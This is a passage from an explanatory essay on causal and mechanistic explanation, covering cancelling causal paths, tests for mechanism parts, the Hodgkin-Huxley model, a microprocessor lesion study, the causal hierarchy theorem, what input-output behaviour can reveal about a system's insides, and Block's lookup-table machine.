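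Knowing all the equations may not be enough either, because people can judge causes differently in two cases whose equations have the same form. Suppose lightning strikes a dry forest while an arsonist drops a match, and either alone would have burned it down. The forest burns if there is lightning or a match, and here there are both. Now suppose a bodyguard puts an antidote into coffee that nobody has poisoned. The drinker survives if there is an antidote or if the coffee is free of poison, and again both conditions hold. Most people would say the match helped cause the fire, but few would say the antidote helped save the drinker.

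Halpern (2008), in *Defaults and Normality in Causal Structures*, concluded that "there must be more to causality than just the structural equations", and added information about what normally happens. In the coffee example, adding a variable for whether the antidote met any poison also helps, which again means knowing more about what happened inside the drinker. Halpern wrote in 2015 that he knew of no convincing way to argue that any definition was right, and that one could at most hope to show that it was useful.

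### Causes whose paths cancel

A cause can also have no overall effect because it works in two opposite ways. Weinberger's *Path-Specific Effects* analyses in detail an example from the philosopher Germund Hesslow. Contraceptive pills produce a chemical in the blood that makes thrombosis (a blood clot) more likely, but they also prevent pregnancy, which itself makes thrombosis more likely.

Suppose, with invented figures, that 1 in 10,000 women who are neither pregnant nor on the pill gets thrombosis. The chemical in the pill causes 4 extra cases per 10,000 women who take it, pregnancy causes 20 extra cases per 10,000 pregnant women, and the pill prevents every pregnancy. The pill's overall effect on thrombosis then depends on how many of the women taking it would otherwise become pregnant.

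| Women who would become pregnant without the pill | Cases per 10,000 without the pill | Cases per 10,000 with the pill | Overall effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 5 | +4 |
| 20% | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| 40% | 9 | 5 | −4 |

In the middle row, a perfect trial with millions of women would show that the pill makes no difference to thrombosis. By Woodward's simple definition, the pill would not be a cause of thrombosis in that population, even though it produces clots in some women and prevents them in others.

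His theory deals with this by distinguishing two kinds of cause. X is a total cause of Y if some intervention on X alone changes Y. It is a direct cause if changing X changes Y while interventions hold every other variable in the model fixed. If we prevent pregnancy in some other way and then give women the pill, cases rise from 1 to 5 per 10,000, so the pill is a direct cause of thrombosis even though it is not a total one. If we added the blood chemical to the model and held it fixed too, the pill would no longer be a direct cause.

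Weinberger defines the effect along one path as the change in the outcome that would occur if the cause acted only through that path. The pill can raise a woman's risk through the chemical while lowering the same woman's risk by preventing a pregnancy. He argues that earlier philosophers misunderstood the example because they treated the overall effect as an average over different groups of women, roughly as if the pill harmed some women and protected others.

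The difference matters when a doctor prescribes the pill for something other than contraception. Suppose a sterilised patient wants it for heavy periods, and her doctor knows only the result for the middle row. The doctor might tell her that the pill won't affect her risk of thrombosis. With these figures, it would multiply that risk by five, because she has no chance of pregnancy and the pill can't lower her risk by preventing one.

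## Explanation as describing parts and their organisation

A doctor who knows that the pill acts both through a chemical in the blood and by preventing pregnancy knows something about how it works. On the mechanistic account, this kind of knowledge explains the pill's effect, and someone who has only measured the effect can't explain it. Philosophers often call those who developed this account from the 1990s onwards the new mechanists. Most of their examples come from biology, where researchers regularly talk about mechanisms.

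### From causal processes to mechanisms

In 1984 Wesley Salmon proposed that causes are connected to their effects by causal processes, which he recognised by their ability to carry a mark. Suppose a rotating lamp in the middle of a round room casts a spot of light that moves along the wall. If someone puts red glass in front of the lamp, the beam stays red all the way to the wall, so the beam is a causal process. If someone instead tapes red film to one place on the wall, the spot turns red there but turns white again as it moves on. The moving spot is therefore not a causal process, and its position at one moment doesn't cause its position at the next. Phil Dowe later replaced marks with conserved quantities such as momentum.

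Salmon's theory suits collisions between billiard balls better than it suits the workings of cells. Machamer, Darden and Craver complained that it was unclear how to apply his ideas to biology. The theory also has trouble with absences as causes. If flowers die because a gardener forgot to water them, no process connects her to their death.

Other new mechanists began with how scientists make discoveries. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, William Bechtel and Robert Richardson's *Discovering Complexity* (1993) described two strategies, decomposition and localisation. A researcher divides what a system does into simpler tasks, then looks for the part that performs each. Localisation can fail, because several parts may share a task. The approach is easiest when components interact more strongly within a part than between parts. Herbert Simon had argued that evolution favours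 such systems, and he illustrated this with a story about two watchmakers. When a customer interrupts, the watchmaker who builds from sub-assemblies loses only the one she is working on, while the one who builds each watch in one go has to start again.

In 1996 Stuart Glennan defined a mechanism as a complex system that produces a behaviour through parts interacting "according to direct causal laws". By 2002 he had replaced the laws with generalisations like Woodward's. Franklin-Hall (2016) points out in *New Mechanistic Explanation and the Need for Explanatory Constraints* that the new mechanists reversed Salmon's project. Salmon used mechanisms to say what causation is, whereas most new mechanists take an account of causation from elsewhere and use it to describe how the parts interact.

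These accounts all stress how parts are organised. A watch weighs the same as its parts combined, however they are arranged, so its weight needs no mechanism in their sense. Its timekeeping does need one, because the watch keeps time only if the gears are in the right places.

### Earlier causes and constituent parts

Salmon distinguished etiological explanations, which cite earlier causes, from constitutive ones, which describe what is going on inside the thing being explained. An etiological explanation of why the Earth has warmed since 1900 cites the carbon dioxide and methane that people have released. A constitutive explanation of how the atmosphere keeps the Earth warm describes what happens to light and heat in the air. Sunlight, which is mainly visible and ultraviolet when it arrives, passes through the air, but carbon dioxide and methane absorb the infrared radiation that the Earth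 gives off, so heat gets in more easily than it gets out. Salmon wrote mostly about earlier causes, and the new mechanists took up the question of parts.

With this distinction we can state their case against the medicine trial:

1. To explain why a medicine makes recovery more likely, one must give some information about the parts and activities that connect the medicine to recovery.
2. A trial's result gives the share of people who recover with the medicine and the share who recover without it.
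3. Those two figures contain no information about what happens in between.
4. So the trial's result doesn't explain why the medicine makes recovery more likely.

The second and third premises are hard to dispute, unless the researchers also measured something along the way. The first is controversial, but Craver supports it with several examples in *When mechanistic models explain*. A student can use Snell's law to calculate how far light will bend when it enters glass without knowing why it bends. Balmer's formula gives the wavelengths of light that hydrogen emits. For the red line, it correctly gives 364.56 × 9/5, or about 656 nanometres, but it doesn't explain why hydrogen emits light at that wavelength. Snell's law is the better example, because Balmer's formula doesn't describe a cause that anyone could change.

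The conclusion doesn't contradict the earlier argument, which was that a trial can explain why so many of the treated children were healthy. That argument didn't claim that a trial explains why the medicine helps. Siegel and Craver's distinction between explaining an event and explaining a regularity therefore resolves much of the dispute.

Some of it remains, because the first premise isn't true of every regularity. Newton explained Galileo's law of free fall without knowing what the falling object was made of or offering a mechanism for gravity. A mechanist could call the Earth and the object the parts, but the pull between them would still have no mechanism. But the water tank with the backup pump shows that people sometimes have to look inside a system to explain even a single event.

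### Testing whether something is a part

A rat has a liver, whiskers and a hippocampus, a structure deep in the brain. Which of them belong to the mechanism by which it finds its way through a maze? In 2007 Craver proposed a test called mutual manipulability. Something belongs to the mechanism for a behaviour if:

- it is inside the system that shows the behaviour;
- some ideal intervention on it changes the behaviour; and
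- some ideal intervention on the behaviour changes what it does.

Running a maze makes a rat's hippocampus more active, and damage to the hippocampus makes the rat worse at finding its way, so the hippocampus passes the test. Craver used the test to rule out the extra blood flow that scanners detect in active regions of the brain. Doing a task increases the flow, but he argued that preventing the increase wouldn't stop anyone from doing the task.

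The rat's heart is a harder case because running makes it beat faster and stopping the heart ends the run, yet nobody thinks the heart is part of how rats remember mazes. A researcher could exclude it by requiring that a part affect navigation in particular, but this is an additional condition.

A deeper problem is that the test requires an impossible intervention on the whole, as Baumgartner and Casini (2025) conclude in *Constitution, Non-Causal Explanation, and Demarcation*. An ideal intervention on the rat's navigation would have to affect its brain only through the navigation. But the navigation partly consists of brain activity, so changing it also changes some of that activity. Franklin-Hall compares this to adding mass to someone's foot, which adds mass to her body without one increase causing the other.

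It also misses parts that have backups. Both kidneys help regulate the concentration of the blood, but if a surgeon removes one, the other compensates.

Harinen (2014), in *Mutual Manipulability and Causal Inbetweenness*, suggested treating parts as steps that lie causally between a system's input and its output. Craver, Glennan and Povich (2021) adopted a similar view in *Constitutive relevance & mutual manipulability revisited*. In one of their examples, a small worm moves when somebody taps its head. To show that a neuron is part of the mechanism, researchers tap the worm while suppressing the neuron and see the movement change. They also stimulate the neuron without a tap and see the worm move. Finally, they tap the worm normally and check that the neuron is active and the worm moves. The neuron's activity must be similar in all the experiments.

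These interventions are possible, but Baumgartner and Casini still object. A neuron that fails one of the experiments may still be part of the mechanism, as a kidney is, so the new test can't rule anything out. The test can also wrongly count something as a part. Their counterexample works roughly like a relay that responds to a switch only in cold weather and drives a motor only in hot weather, so the switch can never work the motor through the relay. But an engineer who did the experiments in different weather could get all the required results, if other things sometimes closed the relay and ran the motor.

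Craver and colleagues also want to count the bracket that holds a bicycle's pedals in place as part of the mechanism, although pedalling doesn't cause the bracket to do anything. If such standing conditions count, it is hard to see why gravity and road friction shouldn't count too.

### Why the steps in between matter

The philosopher Naftali Weinberger argues that if a part is just a step between input and output, explaining by parts replaces one causal explanation with a more detailed one and is not a separate kind of explanation. Weinberger thinks the steps are worth finding because they show the conditions under which the input will continue to produce the output.

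Closing a refrigerator door turns off the light inside by pressing a button. Someone who knows this can predict that pressing the button with a finger will turn off the light while the door is open, and that the light will stay on behind a closed door if the button sticks. Someone who knows only that closing the door turns off the light can't predict either result. Statisticians can sometimes estimate how much of an effect passes through a step without knowing anything else about it.

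Woodward's 2002 definition of a mechanism includes the same idea. It requires a model of a mechanism to show how the output would vary if we changed the parts or their inputs. Craver, too, defends mechanistic explanation partly by its usefulness. He cites Daniel Povinelli's experiments, in which chimpanzees used a stick to push a peanut out of a clear tube with a trap in its floor. Only three of seven learned to push from the side that avoided the trap. When Povinelli turned the tube over, so that the trap was harmlessly on top, they kept following the old rule. Craver takes this as a sign that they hadn't understood how the tube worked. But the old rule still got them the peanut, so their behaviour is weaker evidence for his view than it looks.

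Weinberger's argument explains well why scientists look for intermediate steps. It also counts against the view that mechanisms explain in a way that causes can't. A mechanist can reply that biologists want to know where the parts are and how they fit together, even when they have no intervention in mind. But if those facts made no difference to what the system would do, it is hard to say what they would explain.

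### The nerve impulse: explanation or sketch?

Philosophers have tested these views on a famous piece of biology. A nerve cell at rest has a voltage of about −60 to −70 millivolts across its membrane. During an impulse the voltage shoots up to about +35 and then falls below its resting value. In 1952 Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley published an equation for the current, I, that crosses the membrane of a squid's giant nerve fibre:

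I = C × dV/dt + gK × n⁴ × (V − VK) + gNa × m³ × h × (V − VNa) + gL × (V − VL)

The first term is the current that charges the membrane as its voltage, V, changes. The other terms are the currents of potassium, sodium and other ions. Each of these currents increases with how easily the ions can cross the membrane (the conductance) and with how far V is from the value at which their net flow would stop. The maximum conductance is gK for potassium and gNa for sodium. The variables n, m and h, which lie between 0 and 1 and change with voltage and time, determine how much of that maximum is available. Potassium conductance is proportional to n⁴, so it is about 6% of its maximum when n is 0.5 and about 66% when n is 0.9.

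Hodgkin and Huxley used this equation, and others for n, m and h, to derive the impulse's shape, speed and the threshold for setting it off. They won a Nobel Prize for this work. Yet they insisted that they had given only "an empirical description of the time-course of the changes in permeability" (the membrane's openness to ions). *Thinking About the Nerve Impulse* recounts that the membrane's thickness and composition were still unknown.

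They did have a tentative mechanism in mind, in which sodium could cross the membrane when three particles in it had moved into place and a fourth was not blocking the way. If each of the three was in place with probability m, independently of the others, the probability that all three were in place would be m³, and h would be the probability that the fourth was not blocking the way. But they had used two variables for sodium because this made the curves easier to fit, and they thought quite different equations would have worked as well.

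Craver agrees with Hodgkin and Huxley, and compares their equation to Ptolemy's circles, which astronomers used to predict where the planets would appear without learning why they moved. He thinks Hodgkin and Huxley had at most a sketch of a mechanism, which left out what caused the permeability to change. That cause remained unknown for years, and at meetings of the Biophysical Society between 1965 and 1973, prominent scientists would ask anyone who used the word "channel" to say first that it implied nothing about mechanism. Biochemists later isolated the channels, which are proteins that change shape to let particular ions through.

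Pence (2017), in *Potential Controversies*, replies that Craver misreads Hodgkin and Huxley, and that their model is causal and, in an important sense, explanatory. Some scientists don't share Craver's judgement either. A history of the research, *The crucial decade that ion channels were proven to exist*, credits the 1952 papers with explaining the origins of the impulse, though it notes that they never mention ion channels.

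Craver also argues that an equation by itself doesn't show what causes what, as the flagpole and its shadow illustrate. That is true, but Hodgkin and Huxley also had experimental evidence. They used a voltage clamp, which holds the membrane at a voltage the experimenter chooses, and measured the resulting currents. These interventions on voltage showed that changing it changes the membrane's permeability.

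Hodgkin and Huxley's work explains the shape of the impulse by the way permeability responds to voltage, but not why permeability responds that way. For example, the poison tetrodotoxin stops sodium from crossing the membrane. Setting the sodium conductance, gNa, to zero in the equation correctly predicts that there will be no impulse, but to explain how the poison stops the sodium, a biologist has to describe the channels it blocks. Craver himself accepts that what Hodgkin and Huxley knew about ions and membranes gave them a partial explanation. He and his critics disagree less about the science than about whether to judge the equation alone or together with that knowledge.

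### How much detail, and where to stop

Channels have parts too, and those parts are made of atoms. Some critics accuse the mechanists of valuing detail for its own sake. Franklin-Hall imagines a description of a nerve cell that follows every atom from the arrival of a signal to the release of chemicals at the other end. Such a description could be entirely true and still make the cell harder to understand than a textbook page about channels.

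The mechanists answer that they never said more detail is always better. Craver says a complete description would be "utterly unilluminating" to human beings. The encyclopedia's entry on mechanisms, which Craver co-wrote, requires only that a constitutive explanation include some relevant details about the system's inner workings, and how many depends on the explanation's purpose. It also acknowledges that scientists looking for mechanisms often collect increasingly detailed and frequently irrelevant data. In *Depth* (2008), the philosopher Michael Strevens proposes testing relevance by removing details from a causal story for as long as the rest still leads to the outcome. It makes no difference which particular sodium ion crosses the membrane, so the explanation can omit that detail.

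Deciding how far to break a system down is harder. Bechtel and other mechanists favour what Franklin-Hall calls the cascade view, on which one explains a system by its immediate parts and treats the workings of each part as a separate question. She objects that this looks inconsistent, because if describing a system's parts improves the explanation, describing the parts of those parts should improve it further, and so on down to physics.

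Strevens allows an explanation to take some facts as given, as a framework within which other things make a difference. A physiologist can take it as given that channels open at certain voltages and use this to explain the impulse. This seems right, but it weakens the case against the trial. If the physiologist need not explain why the channels open, a health official may take the whole route from tablet to cure as given and explain the treated children's better health by the tablet. The official's explanation is shallower, but she leaves out the mechanism for the same sort of reason.

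A fundamental law of physics, by definition, has no underlying mechanism. Every mechanistic explanation therefore ends with facts about what happens when something else happens. If such facts could never explain anything, mechanisms built from them would not explain anything either.

### A neuron in four quarters

Franklin-Hall mainly objects that the mechanists have too few rules for telling good explanations from bad ones. Besides the atom-by-atom description, she invents two more bad accounts of how a neuron passes on a signal.

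In one example, the arriving chemicals make the membrane tremble slightly, and the account goes from the trembling to the later entry of calcium. The trembling always happens but has no effect. In the other, a scientist divides the neuron into quarters from end to end. The signal changes the state of the first quarter, which changes the second, and so on until the last quarter releases its chemicals. Every step in this account is true and causal.

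A theory of causation can exclude the trembling, but mechanists usually borrow one from Woodward or someone else. Some, including Machamer, appeal instead to activities such as pulling and binding. They also hold that activities have nothing informative in common, so their account gives no general way to exclude the trembling.

Quarters of a neuron are harder to rule out as real parts. Craver says that real parts should have stable properties, be detectable in several ways, be usable for changing other things, and exist outside odd laboratory conditions. A quarter of a neuron meets all these standards as well as an ion channel does. It also passes the test of mutual manipulability, since disabling any quarter stops the signal and starting the signal changes every quarter. Mechanists could say that real parts are the ones scientists recognise, but then they would only be reporting what scientists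 do.

The charge seems right, although the four quarters aren't always a bad choice. Dividing a nerve by length helps a surgeon who wants to know where along it the signal stops. The quarters are useless for working out what tetrodotoxin or a low-sodium solution would do, and channels are much better for that. So mechanists could choose the parts according to the "what if" questions people want to answer, but they would then be relying on the difference-making account.

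### Disabling a microprocessor one transistor at a time

Biologists often study a part by damaging it and seeing what goes wrong. *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (Jonas and Kording, 2017) tested how much this method can reveal by trying it on a device that engineers already understand completely. The device was the MOS 6502, a chip used in the Apple I and, with slight changes, in the Atari games console. Enthusiasts had photographed the chip's silicon and worked out how its 3,510 transistors were connected. The resulting simulation was accurate enough to run the original games.

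Jonas and Kording disabled one transistor at a time by forcing it to stay on. Each time, they started *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall*, and counted a game as failed if the system never drew the first frame.

| Games that failed | Number of transistors |
|---|---|
| None | 1,565 |
| One | 186 |
| Two | 200 |
| All three | 1,560 |

About 45% of the transistors had no effect on any game, and about as many were necessary for all three. (The published counts add up to 3,511, one more than the number of transistors, but this hardly matters.) The 186 that were necessary for only one game are the easiest to misinterpret. A researcher who knew nothing else about the chip might conclude that it contains *Donkey Kong* transistors, just as people speak of a brain area for faces.

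Jonas and Kording call this kind of finding "grossly misleading". The chip repeatedly fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it and carries it out, for example by adding the numbers in two small stores called registers. Groups of transistors form simple circuits, such as an adder, that any program may use. A transistor can be necessary for one game and not another only because the games need different circuits while starting up. The list of failures does not reveal the adder, the registers or the cycle of instructions.

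These measurements of causal effects were unusually good because the simulated chip is deterministic. Jonas and Kording could run the same game from the same state with and without a given transistor, which is about as close as anyone can come to observing both potential outcomes for one unit. They made more than 10,000 such comparisons and still learned very little about how the chip computes.

A defender of the difference-making account can fairly say that Jonas and Kording intervened on the wrong things. They disabled single transistors in only one way and recorded only whether a picture appeared. They agree that better experiments would have taught them more. If they could have made the chip repeat one sum at every step, they could have located the adder by finding which transistors spoiled the sum when disabled. But to plan that experiment, they would have needed to suspect that the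 chip contained an adder.

The study is also a problem for mechanists who think that a full list of parts and connections is enough. Jonas and Kording had such a list and used it to simulate the chip perfectly, but they still couldn't use it to understand the processor. When they used a program to sort the transistors by their wiring, it found several apparent types, although the chip has only one physical type. Engineering students learn how such a chip works from a description of registers, adders and instructions that mostly doesn't mention transistors.

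## What input–output behaviour leaves open about the inside

Jonas and Kording could disable any transistor, but people who study a medicine or a device in a sealed case can often only change the inputs and record the outputs. Even if they ran every possible experiment of this kind without error, very different systems could give the same results.

### A coin the experimenter can't see

Suppose each patient has a hidden variable, U, which is equally likely to be 0 or 1. X is 1 if the patient gets a treatment, and Y is 1 if she survives. In one system, Y = U. In another, Y = X xor U, so Y is 1 when exactly one of X and U is 1.

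| Coin | Y = U, untreated | Y = U, treated | Y = X xor U, untreated | Y = X xor U, treated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Average | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

Half the patients survive in every column, so the average effect is zero in both systems and no trial of the treatment could distinguish them. Yet the treatment makes no difference to anyone in the first system, while in the second it saves every patient whose coin is 0 and kills every patient whose coin is 1.

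*On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2021) uses nearly the same pair of systems to ask about a patient who took the treatment and died. If Y = U, her coin was 0 and she would have died anyway. If Y = X xor U, her coin was 1 and she would have lived without the treatment. The probability that the treatment caused her death is therefore 0 in one system and 1 in the other. Ann's trial narrowed the range to between 0.5 and 1, but this trial doesn't narrow it at all.

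An experimenter who could see the coin would need only a few patients to tell the systems apart. If she couldn't see it, she would have to rely on temporal stability and try both settings of X on one patient, which she can't do if the patient dies after the first.

### The causal hierarchy theorem

Judea Pearl sorts causal questions into three levels, which he calls seeing, doing and imagining. Asking what a symptom indicates about a disease belongs to seeing, asking whether an aspirin would cure a headache belongs to doing, and asking whether the aspirin was what cured it belongs to imagining. *A Distributional Perspective on Pearl's Causal Hierarchy* (2026) restates the levels in terms of potential outcomes. In those terms, whether the aspirin cured a patient's headache depends on how her potential outcomes with and without the aspirin are paired, and Dawid pointed out that a trial can't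 show this pairing.

The higher levels determine the lower ones. *A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference* (2021) describes going down the levels as a kind of projection. Systems that differ at a higher level can match at a lower one, just as a ball and a cylinder can both cast a round shadow. Bareinboim and colleagues asked how often the lower levels determine the higher ones. They say that a higher level "collapses" to a lower one, for a particular system, if every system that matches it at the lower level also matches it at the higher. If imagining collapsed to doing, experiments could answer every counterfactual question about that system. They proved that the levels almost never collapse, a result called the causal hierarchy theorem.

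If one patient whom the treatment helps and one whom it harms are replaced with one who would live either way and one who would die either way, the treatment affects two fewer people. A trial can't detect this swap, because each pair has exactly one survivor with the treatment and exactly one without it. The two populations that could have produced the results of Ann's trial differ by this swap, made for two thirds of the children.

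The swap also works in reverse. Both versions are impossible only when everyone has the same outcome under one of the treatments, for example when every treated patient survives. An experiment then settles each patient's case, because it shows what would have happened to her under that treatment.

To make "almost never" exact, Bareinboim and colleagues consider all the systems with a given set of variables, where each variable has finitely many values and there are no causal loops. They represent these systems as points in a space, where systems that agree at all three levels share a point. The exceptions take up no volume in this space, so the probability of picking one at random is zero under any smooth probability distribution. For seeing and doing, they proved the stronger result that doing never collapses to seeing, because every system has a counterpart that looks the same to a passive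 observer but responds differently to some intervention.

Nobody picks real systems at random, however. Engineers work hard to build machines that do the same thing every time, and Bareinboim and colleagues give deterministic relationships as an example where a collapse can happen. *Large Language Models as Nondeterministic Causal Models* (2025) argues that programs like ChatGPT are another exception. It concludes that, because of their unusual structure, the probabilities at all three levels take the same form, at least for questions that condition only on the variable with no causes in the model. The theorem is therefore a good reason to demand extra assumptions from anyone who draws counterfactual conclusions from a trial, but it doesn't show that such conclusions are impossible for a particular machine.

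### Two devices that detect odd numbers

If a deterministic device starts from the same state each time, one run on an input shows what the device would do with that input. Someone who had tried every input would know all the potential outcomes and could answer any counterfactual question about the inputs, but still might not know how the device works.

Two devices each read a string of zeros and ones and report whether the number of ones is odd. Each has a register that starts at 0 and can hold any number from 0 to 999.

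- The flipper changes the register whenever it reads a one, writing 1 if the register holds 0 and writing 0 otherwise. At the end it reports "odd" unless the register holds 0.
- The counter adds 1 to the register whenever it reads a one, and goes from 999 back to 0. At the end it divides the total by two and reports "odd" if there is a remainder.

Both give the right answer for every string, so no choice of strings can separate them. Here is what happens with the string 1101:

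| | Flipper's register | Counter's register |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 |
| After 1 | 1 | 1 |
| After 11 | 0 | 2 |
| After 110 | 0 | 2 |
| After 1101 | 1 | 3 |
| Report | Odd | Odd |
| Report if someone first sets the register to 2 | Odd | Even |

Setting the register to 2 separates the devices. The flipper treats 2 like any other nonzero number, while the counter treats it as even. No input string could reveal this difference, because none ever puts a 2 in the flipper's register.

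Reading the registers after the second digit would also show a difference, but it wouldn't prove that the device uses the number it stores. The counter's register might be a leftover display that doesn't affect the answer. Setting the register to 2 and seeing the answer change rules this out.

Whether two devices can be told apart from the outside depends on what people measure. The counter has to divide at the end, so somebody with a good stopwatch might tell the devices apart without opening them. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, describe two iron filings, only one of which is magnetised. Looking at them, weighing them and picking them up reveal no difference, but a magnet does. Joshi and colleagues call a set of hypotheses that the available tests can't tell apart an "equivalence class". The flipper and the counter form such a class for anyone who can only feed in strings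 and read the reports.

The two devices are also more alike than they look. If the counter stores its total in binary, the last digit changes with every 1 in the input and gives the answer by itself. The counter then contains a flipper, plus other digits that do not affect the result.

### The smallest machine that fits

Edward Moore worked out in 1956 what experiments from outside can establish about a machine with a finite number of internal states. His theorem applies to strongly connected machines, in which some sequence of inputs leads from any state to any other. Among all the machines that no experiment can distinguish from a given one, exactly one has the fewest states, apart from differences in labelling.

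We find the simplest machine that produces a given behaviour by merging states that would give the same outputs whatever inputs follow. The counter has 1,000 states. Whether its register holds 4 or 638 makes no difference to any later report, so all the even numbers merge into one state and all the odd numbers into another. The resulting machine switches between two states at each input, as the flipper does in normal use. Behaviour therefore determines the simplest machine that would produce it, but an investigator who assumed this was the actual machine would be wrong about the counter.

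Moore also showed that after any finite set of experiments, other machines would have given the same results so far but would give different results later. A counter that jammed at 999 would pass every test with fewer than a thousand 1s. If the investigator knows an upper limit on the machine's number of states, she can avoid this problem by running long enough tests.

Engineers have a similar result for linear systems, such as simple electrical circuits. In a linear system that starts at rest, doubling the input doubles the output, and the response to two inputs together is the sum of the responses to each. Kalman (1963), in *Mathematical Description of Linear Dynamical Systems*, describes such a system by two equations:

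dx/dt = Fx + Gu

y = Hx

Here u stands for the inputs, y for the outputs, and x for a list of internal quantities, such as the charge on a capacitor. F describes how these quantities affect each other, G how the inputs drive them, and H how they produce the outputs. An engineer can test the system by applying a very short pulse to each input in turn and recording the outputs, which together make up the impulse response.

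Kalman proved that every such system divides into four parts, according to whether the inputs can affect a part and whether the part can affect the outputs. The impulse response depends only on the part that can both be affected by the inputs and affect the outputs. A textbook chapter, *Controllability and Observability*, illustrates this with a system of four variables, one in each part, that responds to inputs exactly as if three of them weren't there.

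One of Kalman's examples is a circuit with a coil and a capacitor. When their values are suitably matched, their effects on the current cancel, and the current always equals the voltage, as it would in a one-ohm resistor. Nobody could discover the coil by applying voltages to the circuit from rest. But if somebody first reached inside and charged the capacitor, a current would flow with no voltage applied, which never happens with a plain resistor.

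Even for the part of a system that inputs can affect and outputs reflect, input–output behaviour determines the internal description only up to a change of coordinates. If one engineer describes two internal quantities separately and another uses their sum and difference, both can predict every output correctly, and the outputs don't determine whose variables correspond to real components. The ambiguity can be worse for circuits whose properties change over time. Kalman noted that two such systems may have the same impulse response even though only one settles down after a disturbance.

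Kalman quoted Moore's theorem beside his own and thought that both were about "the same abstract facts". Knowing the smallest equivalent system is often sufficient to predict the output, but not to repair the system, because a repairer has to deal with the coil.

### Recovering a network's weights from its output

In 1963 Kalman wrote that nothing was known about the same problem for nonlinear systems. Mathematicians have since shown that some nonlinear systems reveal far more about themselves than linear ones do. The best-known examples are neural networks that use the function tanh, an S-shaped curve that rises from −1 to 1. With one input, x, and one layer of hidden units, the output of such a network is:

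Output = b + a₁ × tanh(w₁x + c₁) + a₂ × tanh(w₂x + c₂) + ...

There is one tanh term for each hidden unit, and training sets the values of a, b, c and w. Two obvious changes leave the output the same. We can reorder the hidden units. We can also reverse the sign of every number belonging to one unit, because 2 × tanh(3x + 1) equals −2 × tanh(−3x − 1). With two hidden units, these changes give eight versions of the same network.

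Héctor Sussmann proved in 1992 that if two networks have no redundant units and produce the same output for every input, they have the same number of units and the same weights, up to reordering the units and reversing signs. A unit is redundant if it contributes nothing or only a constant, or if it duplicates another unit apart from its sign.

Fefferman (1994), in *Reconstructing a neural net from its output*, extended the result to networks with any number of layers. Fefferman and Markel, in *Recovering a Feed-Forward Net From Its Output*, explain it with a network in a black box. Someone who can't look inside but can observe the output for any input has enough information, in principle, to work out the number of layers, the number of units in each, and all the weights.

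The proof treats the network's output as a function of complex numbers. The function tanh becomes infinite at evenly spaced points in the complex plane, and a first-layer unit's points are closer together when its weight is larger. The next layer's points crowd closer and closer together around each first-layer point. A mathematician can therefore count the layers by counting the kinds of points, then work out the weights layer by layer from the spacing.

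Some networks have to be excluded. If all the weights are zero, for example, the output is constant and the layers can't be inferred from it. Fefferman and Markel require that no weight be zero, and that the constants added within each layer be nonzero and differ in size. They also rule out certain simple ratios between weights, because the points from two units might otherwise merge, as the odd and even whole numbers combine into one evenly spaced row. A network with randomly chosen weights meets all these conditions with probability 1, but one whose designer has set many weights to zero to reduce computation does not.

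### Why these theorems don't settle the dispute

If the whole function determines the weights, as these results indicate, and the weights determine everything the network does, then behaviour alone seems to be enough to learn the mechanism.

The theorems assume that an investigator knows the whole function, with exact outputs for infinitely many inputs, but she has only a finite number of rounded measurements. Whatever inputs she has tried, a larger tanh network could give the same outputs for all of them and different outputs elsewhere.

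She also has to know beforehand that the box contains a tanh network. Since tanh(x) equals (e²ˣ − 1)/(e²ˣ + 1), a machine that worked with exponentials and had no tanh units could produce exactly the same outputs. The theorem lets her distinguish two tanh networks from each other, but not a tanh network from this machine. Even among neural networks, the result depends on the choice of function. Many newer networks use one that returns z when z is positive and 0 otherwise. With this function, doubling the weights into a unit and halving the weights out of it leaves the network's output unchanged, so she can't determine the size of the weights from the output.

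An investigator who knew all the weights might still not have an explanation. Someone who recovered the weights of a network that detects odd numbers would still have to work out whether it flips, counts or does something else. Jonas and Kording were in this position with the microprocessor, whose wiring they knew completely. Researchers have also found competing explanations that fit the same trained network equally well. The theorems show when behaviour determines a full description of the parts, which is less than the explanation mechanists want.

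### Block's lookup table

In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block described a machine that behaves like an intelligent speaker but has a very simple internal mechanism. Suppose the machine's programmers have stored every sensible typed conversation it could have with a judge in an hour. Each time the judge types a message, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins with everything the two have typed so far, and types the next line.

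The judge couldn't tell this machine from a person, but Block thought it was no more intelligent than a toaster. The intelligence behind its replies belonged to the programmers. He concluded that whether something is intelligent depends on how it produces its behaviour as well as on what the behaviour is.

Someone who only wants good replies for an hour has no reason to care how the machine produces them, but the machine has no replies stored for after the hour. A table could also detect odd numbers. For strings of exactly 20 digits, it would need 1,048,576 rows, and it would have no answer for a string of 21, which the flipper handles without any change. Damage also affects the two differently. Erasing one row of the table ruins the answer to one string, while a fault in the flipper's register could ruin the answers to half of the strings.

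The reasons for a reply also differ. If a person advises the judge to take an umbrella, it may be because she remembers that he mentioned rain and knows that umbrellas keep people dry. The machine gives the same advice because a programmer wrote that line. Both would have given the same replies to any other messages from the judge, so an account of explanation that considered only changes to the inputs would have to treat the two cases alike, which seems wrong.

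A defender of the difference-making account needn't accept this restriction, and can say that the person's advice depends on what the person remembers, that the machine's depends on one row of a table, and that changing either would show this. On this view, the remaining difference between the two speakers is more facts about what depends on what, some of them about what happens inside the speakers. A mechanist who thinks there is more to the difference would have to describe something that no intervention on the parts could reveal, and none of the cases here contains such a thing.

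Others object that Block's machine could never exist. If the judge could send any of a million messages at each of ten turns, the table would need 10⁶⁰ conversations, which is billions of times the number of atoms in the Earth. Block needed the machine only to be possible in principle, because his argument was about what the word "intelligent" means. But the objection matters for investigating a real speaker, because an investigator who knows that the speaker fits inside a room and replies within seconds can rule out the complete table without looking inside. She still has to choose among the smaller mechanisms that would give the same replies.

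## Whether effect estimates can reveal the mechanism

Researchers who have measured the effect of a treatment can try to learn the mechanism by estimating more effects. In mediation analysis, they choose a possible mediator and estimate how much of the total effect passes through it. *Experimental designs for identifying causal mechanisms* (Imai, Tingley and Yamamoto, 2013) offers this method as an answer to the criticism that experiments treat the world as a black box. The paper defines a causal mechanism as a process in which the treatment changes a mediator and this change affects the outcome. Mechanists want to know more than this, but even this much is hard to learn from effect estimates.

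### Direct and indirect effects

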